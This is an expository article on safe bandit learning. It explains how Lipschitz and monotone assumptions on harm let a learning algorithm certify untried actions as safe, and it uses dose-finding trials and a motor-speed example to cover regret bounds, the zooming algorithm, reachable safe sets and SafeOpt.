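# Lipschitz and monotone response models in safe bandit learning

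## What must a learner assume before it can try anything safely?

In a bandit problem, a learner, usually an algorithm, repeatedly picks one action from a set and sees a noisy outcome of that action only. In safe bandit learning, each action has an unknown average benefit and an unknown average harm, and the learner must keep the harm below a fixed limit while it searches for the most beneficial action. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, list typical uses: choosing stimulation patterns for patients with spinal injuries, tuning robot controllers, and recommending films without annoying the viewer.

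Before it tries a new action, the learner has to infer that action's harm from actions it has already tried, so it must assume something about how harm varies between actions. The two main assumptions in the field are that the response is Lipschitz, meaning harm changes no faster than a known rate as the action changes, and that it is monotone, meaning harm never falls as the action increases.

### A dose trial as a bandit problem

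According to *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019), bandit models began in the 1930s as a simple way to describe a clinical trial. Suppose patients arrive one at a time, and patient t receives a dose a_t between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest dose under consideration. Nobody knows the reward function f(a), which is the probability that dose a helps, or the constraint function g(a), which is the probability that it causes a serious side effect.

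The threshold τ is the highest toxicity the doctors will accept. Early trials typically look for the dose whose toxicity lies closest to 33%, as *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (2017) describes them, so take τ = 0.33. The margin of a dose is τ − g(a), and a dose with toxicity 0.13 therefore has a margin of 0.20. (Some papers, that of Sui and colleagues among them, have a single function whose values must stay *above* a level. Flipping the sign gives the form used here.)

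Regret measures what learning costs. If a* is the most beneficial dose with g(a*) ≤ τ, the regret after T patients is

R_T = Σ [f(a*) − f(a_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

If a learner gives every patient a dose that helps 20% of them, when an allowed dose would help 50%, its regret grows by 0.3 per patient. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of patients, T, means the learner never improves. With a good algorithm, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

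The doctors never observe g(a) itself. They observe whether a patient fell ill, which is g(a) plus noise. Most papers assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, roughly that large deviations are no likelier than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a yes-or-no outcome σ = 0.5 always suffices. If n patients receive the same dose, their average outcome misses g(a) by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/2σ²). Setting this equal to a tolerated error probability δ and solving for n gives

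n = 2σ² log(2/δ)/ε².

With σ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the count is 265 patients. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples it to about 1,060. Adding ε to the observed average then gives an upper confidence bound on toxicity, and subtracting ε gives a lower bound.

The average can exceed the true toxicity by ε, and the upper bound is another ε above the average, so the bound may be 2ε above the true toxicity. To be confident of showing that a dose is safe, the trial therefore needs ε to be at most half its margin, which takes 265 patients for a margin of 0.20 and 1,060 for a margin of 0.10. These counts are for one dose, checked once. For bounds that hold on ten doses at once, δ must be split ten ways, which raises the count from 265 to about 380 per dose, and a learner that checks its bounds after every patient needs even wider ones. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and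 López-Ibáñez, 2021) puts the budget of an expensive optimisation problem at ten to a few thousand evaluations, which testing every dose separately would often exhaust.

The learner also needs a safe seed, meaning one or more actions known to be safe before learning begins. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" in their setting because the constraint applies from the first round. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, do not need a separate seed because their model assumes that a zero dose causes zero harm, which makes the zero dose a known safe action.

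### What a safety guarantee covers

Papers in this field use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. The weakest limits only the average harm over the whole trial. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives an example with two treatments. One helps half the time and never harms, and the other always helps but always harms. Under an average limit of 0.33, the best plan for 300 patients gives 99 of them the treatment that is certain to harm them and gives the rest the harmless one.

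Applying the limit to each round does not by itself solve this problem. Pacchiano and colleagues study a constraint in expectation, along with a stricter version. Under the constraint in expectation, the learner draws its action at random, and only the average harm over the draw must stay below τ. In the two-action example, every patient then has a 33% chance of receiving the harmful treatment. Chen and colleagues object to an earlier version of this formulation for that reason.

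Stage-wise safety is stronger because it requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action tried from the first round to the last satisfies g(a_t) ≤ τ. This is the standard meaning of safety in work on Lipschitz and monotone constraints. It limits only the expected harm of each action, so at a dose that counts as safe under τ = 0.33, up to a third of patients may suffer the side effect.

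Where harm comes in degrees, say as a score on a blood test, one may want to limit the harm that each patient actually experiences. Dragazis and Pacchiano argue that a bound on the mean is too weak when the dose also affects the spread of outcomes, since a higher dose may be less predictable as well as more toxic on average. They derive a sufficient condition. Written for a single dose whose noise has scale σ(a), it reads

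g(a) + σ(a)·√(2 log(1/δ)) ≤ τ.

With δ = 0.01, the square root is about 3.03. To keep one patient's score under 0.33 with 99% probability, the mean score must stay below about 0.18 if the noise scale is 0.05, and below 0.03 if it is 0.10. Another way to handle realised harm is to include it in the definition of g. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) targets the highest dose at which the *probability* that a patient's measured toxicity reaches a threshold remains acceptable. That probability is an ordinary constraint function, so the usual methods apply to it.

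Finally, a method may allow some violations. Kim and colleagues distinguish problems that allow no failures from problems that allow a limited number, such as crashes of a costly simulation. The method of Chen and colleagues allows some violations. It treats an action as permissible until the *lower* confidence bound on its harm exceeds τ, and it drops each unsafe action after a number of plays that grows only with log T. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the expected number of unsafe doses by a quantity that, for a fixed δ, does not grow with the size of the trial. It also guarantees that, with high probability, average toxicity will not exceed the threshold by more than a small amount.

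Both algorithms begin by trying every action once, so in a dose trial, one of the first patients receives the largest dose on the list. Chen and colleagues have in mind harms such as somewhat more nausea than one would wish. Trying every dose seems reasonable for harms like that, but it is hard to defend when the side effect is death.

### Heaven or Hell

A learner cannot guarantee zero safety violations when it tries a new action unless it assumes some structure in how responses vary across actions. Suppose a trial has a seed dose that helps 20% of patients and one untried dose. In world A, the untried dose helps 50% and has a toxicity of 0.05. In world B, its toxicity is 0.90. The seed dose behaves identically in both worlds, so testing it cannot show whether the other dose is safe.

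Until the learner first gives the new dose, its data have the same distribution in A and in B, so the probability p that it *ever* gives the new dose is also the same. Stage-wise safety in world B requires p ≤ δ. With δ = 0.01, the learner in world A stays on the seed forever with probability at least 0.99, and its expected regret over 1,000 patients is at least 0.99 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 297. This bound grows in proportion to the number of patients. Even a million patients on the seed, enough to estimate its toxicity almost exactly, would not loosen the limit on p.

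Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, named this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk it. They state the problem for environments where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, restate it for two actions with unlimited gain and unlimited loss, where a learner can do no better than guess.

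Every guarantee in the literature relies on an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds or lets the learner tell them apart. Liaw and Plaut group earlier theory by its assumption. Much of it assumes that all errors are recoverable, which rules out Hell. Some gives the learner the constraint in advance, and some lets it ask a mentor. Even with a mentor, Plaut and colleagues assume that what the learner finds out in one situation carries over to similar ones, because otherwise it would have to ask about every new situation. Liaw and Plaut drop the mentor and rely on a Lipschitz assumption, even where a single mistake can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

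### Lipschitz and monotone responses

A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of actions a and a′,

|g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ L·d(a, a′),

where d is a distance between actions. For doses the distance is just |a − a′|, and L is the most that toxicity can change per unit of dose.

A function g is monotone if a ≤ a′ always implies g(a) ≤ g(a′).

Neither the Lipschitz property nor monotonicity implies the other. The function g(a) = 0.2 + 0.1·sin(10a) has a slope no steeper than 1, so it is Lipschitz with L = 1, but it is not monotone because it rises and falls between 0.1 and 0.3. A step function that equals 0.1 below dose 0.6 and 0.8 from there on is monotone but not Lipschitz for any L. Two doses 0.001 apart on either side of the step differ in toxicity by 0.7, a rate of 700, and the rate grows without bound as the doses get closer together.

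The two assumptions also differ in which other doses they let the learner treat as safe. If g is monotone, evidence that one dose is safe also covers every lower dose, with no constant to estimate, but it doesn't show that any higher dose is safe. A Lipschitz bound extends the evidence to nearby doses on both sides, out to a distance that depends on the margin and on L. The certified safe set contains the actions that the data and the assumptions together prove safe at a given time. It starts as the seed, plus any actions the assumption immediately adds, and grows as evidence comes in.

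The certified set may stop growing before it contains every safe action. Sui and colleagues define the reachable safe set as every action that repeated certification from the seed could ever add. If toxicity rises above the threshold and falls below it again at higher doses, a learner relying on a Lipschitz bound may never reach those higher safe doses. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best *reachable* action and make no claim about the best safe action overall. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) criticizes such methods for this limitation and for needing a known Lipschitz constant. The reachable set also depends on the certification method. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines one using only a statistical model of the constraint, without a Lipschitz constant.

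### Gaussian processes and the RKHS norm

That statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown function's values at any finite set of actions as jointly normal. A kernel k(a, a′) gives their correlations, which are typically large for actions close together and small for actions far apart, so data on one action shift the predictions for its neighbours. For example, if k(a, a) = 1 for every action and the learner makes one observation with noise variance 0.25, the model's variance falls from 1 to 0.2 at the tried action and to 0.8 at an action whose correlation with it is 0.5. The variance doesn't change where the correlation is zero. After t observations, every action has a predicted value μ_t(a) and a standard deviation σ_t(a), and the confidence bounds are μ_t(a) ± β_t·σ_t(a) for some multiplier β_t.

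The difficulty is the multiplier. The true toxicity curve is a fixed fact and not a random draw, so, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain, the model's own uncertainty does not automatically yield bounds that hold for every action in every round. The usual remedy is to cap the curve's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This is the space of functions that one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred on different actions, together with the limits of such sums. The norm is large for functions that are tall or change sharply over short distances. If the norm is at most B and the noise has scale R, a common choice is

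β_t = B + R·√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where γ_t, the information gain, is the most that t observations can reveal about the function under the model.

An RKHS bound is a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz bound. With the popular Gaussian kernel of length scale ℓ, an RKHS norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, but a curve with a single kink can be Lipschitz and still lie outside the space. The RKHS bound is also harder to justify. A pharmacologist might guess how much toxicity one more milligram could add, but B has no such interpretation, and Fiedler and colleagues consider it very difficult to derive from what practitioners know.

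### Errors about benefit and errors about harm

The consequences of a wrong assumption are quite different depending on whether it is about f or g. Many trial designs assume that benefit rises with dose. Shen and colleagues point out that this may fail for newer, molecularly targeted cancer drugs, whose benefit can level off. A learner that wrongly assumes a rising f may settle on the wrong dose and lose reward, but this error won't cause any patient to receive a forbidden dose as long as the learner's beliefs about g are correct.

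A false assumption about g voids the guarantee, because the probability 1 − δ accounts only for bad luck in the data. Suppose the true response is the step response again, but the learner assumes L = 1. From evidence that toxicity is 0.1 at dose 0.5, it calculates that toxicity at dose 0.7 is at most 0.3, which is below the threshold, when it is actually 0.8. Data from more patients at dose 0.5 would only tighten the bound there and strengthen the false conclusion.

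A learner that makes a Lipschitz assumption can err on the side of safety by choosing a large L. Too large an L wastes trials and reward, but one that is too small endangers patients. Monotonicity has no parameter to adjust in this way, because toxicity either rises with dose throughout or does not.

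## What does a smooth reward buy when no trial is dangerous?

Suppose for now that no action can do harm, so a learner may try anything and can lose only reward. Its regret is then the baseline for measuring how much regret safety requirements add. Such problems are common. In *X-Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010) mention pricing a new product, setting the transmission power of a wireless system and tuning the temperature of a chemical reaction.

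Each action is now a point in the cube [0,1]^d, where d is the number of settings the learner can adjust. For example, d is 1 for a dose and 5 for a robot controller with five parameters. The reward f is Lipschitz with constant L, where the distance between two actions is the largest difference in any single setting. Without an assumption like this, no learner can guarantee finding a near-optimal action, because the cube contains infinitely many actions and the reward could be high only at a single point that the learner never tries.

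### The grid argument

In the simplest method, the learner lays a grid with spacing h over the cube and plays only the grid points. There are about h^(−d) of them, and the learner chooses among them with a standard algorithm for finitely many actions, such as UCB1, which always plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound.

Restricting the learner to a grid can lose reward because the best action may fall between grid points. Some grid point lies within h of the best action, so playing it loses at most Lh per round, or LhT over T rounds.

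The learner also loses reward while finding the best grid point. If it divides T rounds among K points, each gets T/K trials, and the average outcome at each point is off by about √(K/T). The learner cannot tell apart points whose rewards differ by less than that, so it loses about √(K/T) per round, or √(KT) in total. With K = h^(−d), the total is √(T·h^(−d)).

A finer grid reduces the rounding loss but adds points to learn about. Up to a constant factor, the total is smallest when the two losses are equal:

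LhT = √(T·h^(−d)), so h = (L²T)^(−1/(d+2)),

and the regret is of order L^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

With T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the grid in one dimension has a spacing of 0.01 and 100 points, and the regret is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. In five dimensions the spacing grows to 0.139, but the grid has about 19,000 points, which leaves about 52 trials for each, and the regret is about 139,000. Reducing the regret per round to 0.01 in five dimensions would take 10^14 rounds.

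A larger L also hurts more in higher dimensions. Multiplying L by eight doubles the regret in one dimension and multiplies it by 4.4 in five. (The formula for h uses L, so a learner that does not know L needs another method.)

### Why no algorithm beats the grid on every reward

Kleinberg (2004), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for the Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem*, showed that in one dimension the grid method achieves regret of T^(2/3) up to a logarithm, and that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller exponent. The best earlier results had left the achievable regret somewhere between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4). The grid method achieves the best possible exponent even though it treats its points as an unordered list, ignoring the evidence that a trial at one point gives about its neighbours.

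Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a short proof. It divides the cube into equal cells and gives every action a mean reward of 1/2, except in one cell, where the mean rises to 1/2 + ε at the centre. With L = 1 this bump is 2ε wide, so it could be in any of about (1/2ε)^d cells. Telling a mean of 1/2 + ε from a mean of 1/2 takes about 1/ε² trials. Trials in one cell don't help the learner tell which of the other cells holds the bump, so it has to search them separately, which takes about ε^(−(d+2)) trials, ignoring constants. With fewer rounds than that, it spends most of them in the wrong cells and loses ε each time. Setting ε = T^(−1/(d+2)) gives a total loss of order εT = T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which matches the grid's loss.

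For a million rounds in one dimension, ε is 0.01. There are 50 cells, and each needs about 10,000 trials, so the search alone takes half the rounds.

Slivkins uses a simulation to show that the learner gains nothing by trying actions away from the centres of the cells. Halfway down the side of the bump, for example, an outcome has the same distribution as one generated by using an outcome from the centre with probability 1/2 and tossing a fair coin otherwise. A trial off the centre therefore gives no more information than a trial at the centre.

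This proof uses a different bump for each T. Kleinberg nested ever narrower bumps inside one another to show that, for any algorithm, there is a single reward function for which the regret repeatedly returns to nearly T^(2/3) as T grows.

More smoothness does not solve the dimension problem either. Kleinberg points to a reward that is flat except in one of the 2^d corners of the space. The learner may lose an amount of order 2^d while it looks for that corner, no matter how smooth the function is or how precise the observations are. With 30 settings, 2^d is about a billion. The stronger assumption of convexity does help, and Kleinberg gives an algorithm for smooth convex costs with regret of order d³·T^(3/4).

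### The zooming algorithm

Many rewards are easier to learn than a hidden bump because they slope up towards their best action. A learner can keep its grid coarse where the reward is clearly poor and refine it only where the reward is good. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008) turned this idea into the zooming algorithm in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*. The algorithm works with any known distance between actions, such as the distance between banner ads in a tree of product categories.

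In Slivkins's version, with L = 1, the algorithm keeps a list of active actions, which starts empty, and works as follows.

1. After n plays of an active action a, its confidence radius is r(a) = √(2 log T/(n+1)). With high probability, the average reward of a misses f(a) by at most r(a).
2. Action a *covers* every action within distance r(a). The reward of a covered action differs from f(a) by at most r(a), which is no more than the uncertainty about f(a) itself, so there is no reason yet to try it separately.
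3. If some action is not covered, the algorithm adds one such action to the list.
4. It then plays the active action with the highest index, which is the average reward plus 2r(a). One r(a) allows for noise and the other for distance, so the index is an upper bound on the reward of everything that a covers.

Suppose T = 1,000,000 and the algorithm starts with dose 0.5. After 110 plays, the radius of dose 0.5 drops below 0.5, which leaves doses 0 and 1 uncovered. The algorithm then activates one of them, say dose 1. If dose 1 is poor, the algorithm soon stops playing it, so its radius stays wide and nearby doses stay off the list. If dose 1 is good, the algorithm keeps playing it, its radius shrinks, and the algorithm adds nearby doses to the list.

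The analysis rests on the inequality Δ(a) ≤ 3r(a), which holds for any action a that the algorithm plays, where Δ(a) = f(a*) − f(a) is the gap between a and the best action. Some active action always covers a*, so the highest index is at least f(a*), and the index of the action played is at most f(a) + 3r(a). The algorithm therefore plays a at most about 18 log T/Δ(a)² times. The inequality also implies that active actions with gaps of at least Δ lie more than Δ/3 apart, because an action becomes active only when it is outside the radius of every other active action. Active actions with a gap of 0.3 are therefore at least 0.1 apart, while those with a gap of 0.03 may be as close as 0.01.

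### The zooming dimension

The regret from a region depends on how many well-separated actions fit into it. Let N(r) be the number of sets of diameter r/3 needed to cover the actions with gaps between r and 2r. Each set contains at most one active action, which is played about 1/r² times at a loss of about r per play, so it adds about 1/r to the regret. The zooming dimension d_z is the smallest number for which N(r) ≤ C·r^(−d_z) at every r, for some constant C. Summing these contributions gives a regret of order T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)), up to logarithms. This is the grid's rate with d_z in place of d, and the algorithm does not need d_z as an input. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve this exponent as a function of d_z.

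If the reward falls linearly from its peak, as in 1 − |a − a*|, the actions with gaps up to r fill a cube of side 2r. A fixed number of sets covers this cube at every scale, so d_z = 0 and the regret is of order √T for any number of settings. If the peak is rounded, as in 1 − |a − a*|², these actions fill a much wider cube, with a side of order √r, which takes about r^(−d/2) sets to cover, so d_z = d/2. With a hidden bump, almost every action is nearly as good as the best, and refinement gains nothing. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) also notes that adaptive grids do not improve the worst case.

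The table gives the regret after a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Settings (d) | Hidden bump | Rounded peak | Pointed peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 139,000 | 46,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 316,000 | 139,000 | 1,000 |

A learner can also get the √T rate for rounded peaks if it is given the way the reward rounds off. HOO, the algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues, repeatedly halves the cube to form a tree. For each part, it computes an upper bound on the best reward there from the average outcome and allowances for noise and for variation within the part. In each round, it starts from the whole cube, moves repeatedly into the half with the higher bound, and plays an action in the first part it has not tried before. If the reward near its peak falls off like |a − a*|^α and α is given, HOO can use |a − a′|^α as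 its measure of distance. The reward then falls off roughly in proportion to distance from the peak, as it does at a pointed peak.

The number of settings still affects the loss through the constants, which the table leaves out. For a rounded peak, Bubeck and colleagues' bound on the loss after a million rounds is about 20 million in one dimension and about 810 million in five, although the loss cannot exceed one million when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Much of the bound must be slack in the proof, but they argue that exponential growth with d is natural, because the learner has to search the whole cube before it can climb the right peak. A √T rate is therefore weak evidence of how much a learner with many settings will lose in a run of realistic length.

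These methods need little smoothness. *Improved Rates for the Stochastic Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Ortner and Szepesvári, 2007) requires it only at the maxima, and Slivkins notes that the zooming analysis uses the Lipschitz condition only between the best action and the others. A steep drop in reward between two mediocre actions therefore does not invalidate their guarantees. But a learner that relies on a Lipschitz bound for safety needs the bound to hold at whatever action it tries next.

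### Short lists and plateaus

Many dose trials offer only a few doses, and when the number of doses is finite, regret can grow as slowly as log T. For this case, *Lipschitz Bandits* (Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere, 2014) derives a lower bound that depends on the actual rewards and gives an algorithm that matches it.

For continuous actions, *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* (Potfer and Perchet, 2026) improves the regret bound when many actions are equally good, by calculating the regret from each region directly. Where the gap is Δ, the learner needs cells with sides of about Δ, and ruling out one cell takes about 1/Δ² trials at a loss of Δ each. A cell of volume Δ^d therefore adds about 1/Δ to the regret, which is 1/Δ^(d+1) per unit of volume. The regret bound is the integral of 1/Δ^(d+1) over all suboptimal actions, times log T, with a cap where the gaps are too small to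 detect in T rounds. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound for the part of the integral with larger gaps.

Suppose a drug's benefit rises in a straight line up to dose 0.6 and then levels off, which Shen and colleagues warn can happen with targeted cancer drugs. The zooming dimension is 0, so the older analysis gives a regret of order √T, or about 1,000 after a million rounds. The new bound is of order T^(1/3), or about 100, because most trials use doses on the plateau and add no regret.

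Patients' outcomes may also arrive late. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) still treats the zooming rate as the best known when there are no delays, and proves that a known delay budget D adds about √D to the regret.

### When the reward only rises

If the reward is monotone and nothing is forbidden, there is nothing to learn. The largest action is a best action, so the learner plays it in every round and has zero regret, whatever the number of settings. If the reward rises with only some of the settings, the learner fixes those at their maximum and searches over the rest. With one monotone setting out of five, the worst-case figure for a million rounds falls from 139,000 to 100,000. (A safety constraint can block this shortcut, since the maximum may be forbidden.)

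Now suppose that harm also rises continuously with the dose. The allowed doses run from 0 up to the dose at which g reaches τ, and since benefit rises too, that dose is the best one allowed. The learner only has to find it and no longer needs to compare rewards. If it settles on a dose that is too low by s, it loses at most Ls per patient, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f.

If overdoses didn't matter, the learner could find the threshold dose, where g crosses τ, by bisection. It would give dose 0.5 until the confidence bounds on g(0.5) were both above or both below τ. It would then discard the half of the range that cannot contain the threshold dose and repeat at the midpoint of the remaining half. Ten steps narrow the range to about 0.001.

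The number of patients this takes depends on how steeply g crosses τ. If a dose a is 0.1 from the threshold dose and the slope is 1, g(a) differs from τ by 0.1. The learner then needs about 1,060 patients to tell whether g(a) is above or below τ, by the earlier count for a margin of 0.10. If the slope is 0.1, the difference is only 0.01, and the learner needs about 106,000 patients.

Bisection is not safe, however. If the threshold dose is 0.3 and the slope is 1, the opening dose of 0.5 exceeds the limit by 0.2, and about 265 patients receive it before the learner can be sure it is too high. Regret does not penalize this mistake, because an overdose with a higher benefit than the best allowed dose counts as negative regret. A learner that must keep every dose within the limit has to approach the threshold from below.

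## How does a Lipschitz bound show that an untried action is safe?

To approach a threshold from below, a learner must show that a slightly higher action is safe before trying it. If harm is Lipschitz, the learner can take an upper bound on the harm of a nearby action and add the most that harm could change between the two actions.

### The certification rule

Let u(x) be the upper confidence bound on g(x), the harm of action x. An action x′ is safe if

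u(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ.

The proof takes one line:

g(x′) ≤ g(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ u(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds whenever the confidence bound is correct, and the third is the rule's condition. For example, if u(x) = 0.7, τ = 1 and L = 1, the rule certifies every action within 0.3 of x as safe.

Given a valid L, only the second inequality can fail by chance. If the confidence bounds hold for all actions and all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, then all the certificates are simultaneously correct with at least that probability. The same guarantee therefore holds even if the learner builds a chain of a hundred certificates, each depending on the one before.

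### Approaching the threshold in steps

After certifying a new action, the learner can try it, bound its harm and apply the rule again from there. Suppose a is the speed of a motor in thousands of revolutions per minute, and g(a) = 0.5a is its vibration, on a scale where the limit τ is 1, so the fastest safe speed is 2. The learner is given that L = 1 is a valid bound and that speed 0 is safe. For now, assume it measures vibration without noise.

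At speed 0 the vibration is 0 and the margin is 1, so the rule certifies speeds up to 1. At speed 1 the vibration is 0.5 and the margin is 0.5, so the rule certifies speeds up to 1.5. At speed 1.5 the margin is 0.25, so the next speed is 1.75. The learner keeps getting closer to 2 but never reaches it.

Let r be the remaining distance to speed 2 and s the slope of g, here 0.5. The margin is s·r, and the rule allows a step of s·r/L, so the new distance is

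r − s·r/L = (1 − s/L)·r.

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − s/L, which is 1/2 in this example. After eight steps the distance has shrunk from 2 to 2/256, or about 0.008.

If the slope s equalled the Lipschitz bound L, the learner would reach the threshold in one step, but when L is much larger than s, every step is short. L must be at least as large as the response's steepest slope anywhere, so a steep stretch far from the threshold also slows the approach.

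Progress is much slower if the response flattens out near the limit. With g(a) = 1 − (2 − a)²/4, vibration also starts at 0 and reaches 1 at speed 2, and its slope never exceeds 1 on the way. The margin at distance r is r²/4, so the steps shrink much faster than the distance. Getting within 0.01 of speed 2 takes about 390 steps instead of eight.

### When the learner needs more trials instead of more steps

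When measurements are noisy, the learner has only a confidence interval for g(x). If the interval has width w, the upper bound can be as high as g(x) + w, in which case the rule allows a step of only (margin − w)/L.

Suppose w = 0.1 at every speed the learner tries, and the worst case occurs each time. With the straight-line response, the learner tries speeds 0, 0.9, 1.35, 1.575 and so on, which now approach 1.8 instead of 2. At 1.8 the margin is 0.1, which equals w, so the rule certifies no higher speed. To go further, the learner has to narrow the interval by repeating trials at speeds it has already certified. In general, without narrowing the interval, the learner can get no closer than w/s to the threshold action.

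Narrowing the interval takes far more trials as the learner nears the threshold. Suppose the learner tests each speed until w is half the margin and then moves as far as the rule allows. The distance to the threshold shrinks by at least a quarter per step, so 19 steps bring it within 0.01. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring the need to split δ among the speeds, the first speed takes about 42 trials and the nineteenth about 1.3 million. The total is roughly 3 million. Stopping within 0.1 of the threshold would take 11 steps and about 31,000 trials, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many trials, though fewer than twice as many steps.

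### The reachable safe set

Since no finite number of trials reveals g exactly, Sui and colleagues ask what a learner could certify if it knew g only to within ε. For a set S of safe actions, define R_ε(S) as S together with every action x′ for which some x in S satisfies

g(x) + ε + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ.

Applying R_ε repeatedly to the seed S₀ until it adds nothing new gives the reachable safe set R̄_ε(S₀). In the motor example with ε = 0.1, this set contains the speeds below 1.8.

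The set also depends on which actions are on the list. Suppose the motor has settings only at multiples of 0.1 and there is no noise. At speed 1.9 the margin is 0.05, too small to cover the 0.1 step to the next setting, so the learner never certifies speed 2, even though that speed is safe.

The reachable set may also leave out safe actions beyond an unsafe gap. Suppose the motor resonates at certain speeds. Its vibration rises in a straight line to the limit at speed 2, peaks at 1.5 at speed 3, and falls back to the limit at speed 4 and to 0.5 at speed 5. The speeds between 2 and 4 are unsafe and separate two ranges of safe speeds.

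Applying the rule repeatedly from speed 0 can never certify a speed past the summit. The rule certifies *every* action within a certain distance of x, so a step that reached beyond speed 4 would also certify speed 3, which is unsafe. The rule never certifies an unsafe action while its assumptions hold.

If the motor produces more at higher speeds, the best safe speed is 5, but the learner will settle just below 2 however long it runs. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) note in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that a learner may miss the best action because the safe region around it can be entirely separate from the seed.

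No algorithm with the same Lipschitz assumption could guarantee the safety of more actions. For a finite list of actions and no noise, let h(x′) be the smallest value of g(x) + L·d(x, x′) over all reachable actions x. h is Lipschitz with the same L and agrees with g on every reachable action. It exceeds τ at every other action, since otherwise the rule would have certified that action too. In the motor example, h keeps rising with slope 1 beyond speed 2 and gives a vibration of about 4 at speed 5. A learner that tries only reachable speeds gets the same data whether the true response is g or h, so it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again at speed 5.

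The learner can get to the far side if it has a second seed there. It may also find a way around if it controls another setting. For example, if extra damping suppressed the resonance, the learner could raise the damping, increase the speed past 4 and then lower the damping again, with every combination along the way safe. (A monotone response has no far side to reach, because harm never comes down again.)

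Even when there is no unsafe gap, a stretch of actions whose constraint values are just below the threshold can keep the learner from reaching the actions beyond it unless ε is very small. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* includes a test of this kind, in which the seed is at 0 and the learner must estimate the constraint very precisely between 0 and 2.3 before it can reach the best action on the other side.

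### SafeOpt

The certification rule determines which actions are allowed, but the learner still has to choose among them. SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses a Gaussian process model to make that choice.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to robotics by separating the reward from the constraint. An aggressive controller, for instance, may follow its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar, 2023) restates SafeOpt for a cost that must stay below a limit, which is the sign convention used here.

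The learner starts with a finite list of actions, a safe seed S₀, a valid L, and Gaussian process models of the reward f and the harm g. In each round t, it does the following.

1. It computes confidence intervals for the harm and the benefit of every action, using the model's prediction plus or minus √β_t standard deviations. It then intersects each interval with those from earlier rounds, so the bounds can only tighten.
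2. It updates the certified safe set S_t, which contains every action x′ for which some x in the previous set satisfies u(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ.
3. It finds the possible maximisers M_t. These are the actions in S_t whose upper bound on benefit is at least as high as the best lower bound on benefit in S_t. No other certified action can be the best one.
4. It finds the expanders G_t. An action x in S_t is an expander if ℓ(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ for some x′ outside S_t, where ℓ(x) is the *lower* bound on harm. In other words, x would certify something new if it turned out to be as harmless as the data allow.
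5. Among the possible maximisers and expanders, it tries the action with the widest interval for either harm or benefit.

The learner can stop once no interval in M_t or G_t is wider than ε. It then recommends the certified action with the highest lower bound on benefit.

Suppose the motor has settings 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.4, and the learner has certified the first three. The table shows its confidence intervals.

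| Speed | Vibration | Output | Possible maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 | no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.90 | yes | yes |

The best lower bound on output is 0.40, at speed 1. Speed 0 cannot match it, but speed 0.5 still might. Speed 1 is the only expander. A vibration of 0.35 there would certify speeds up to 1.65. The widest interval among the candidate speeds is the output at speed 1, with a width of 0.50, so SafeOpt tries speed 1. If later trials lower the upper bound on its vibration to 0.60, speed 1.4 joins the certified set. If they instead raise the lower bound above 0.60, speed 1 stops being an expander, and SafeOpt's only remaining reason to study its vibration is to choose the best speed.

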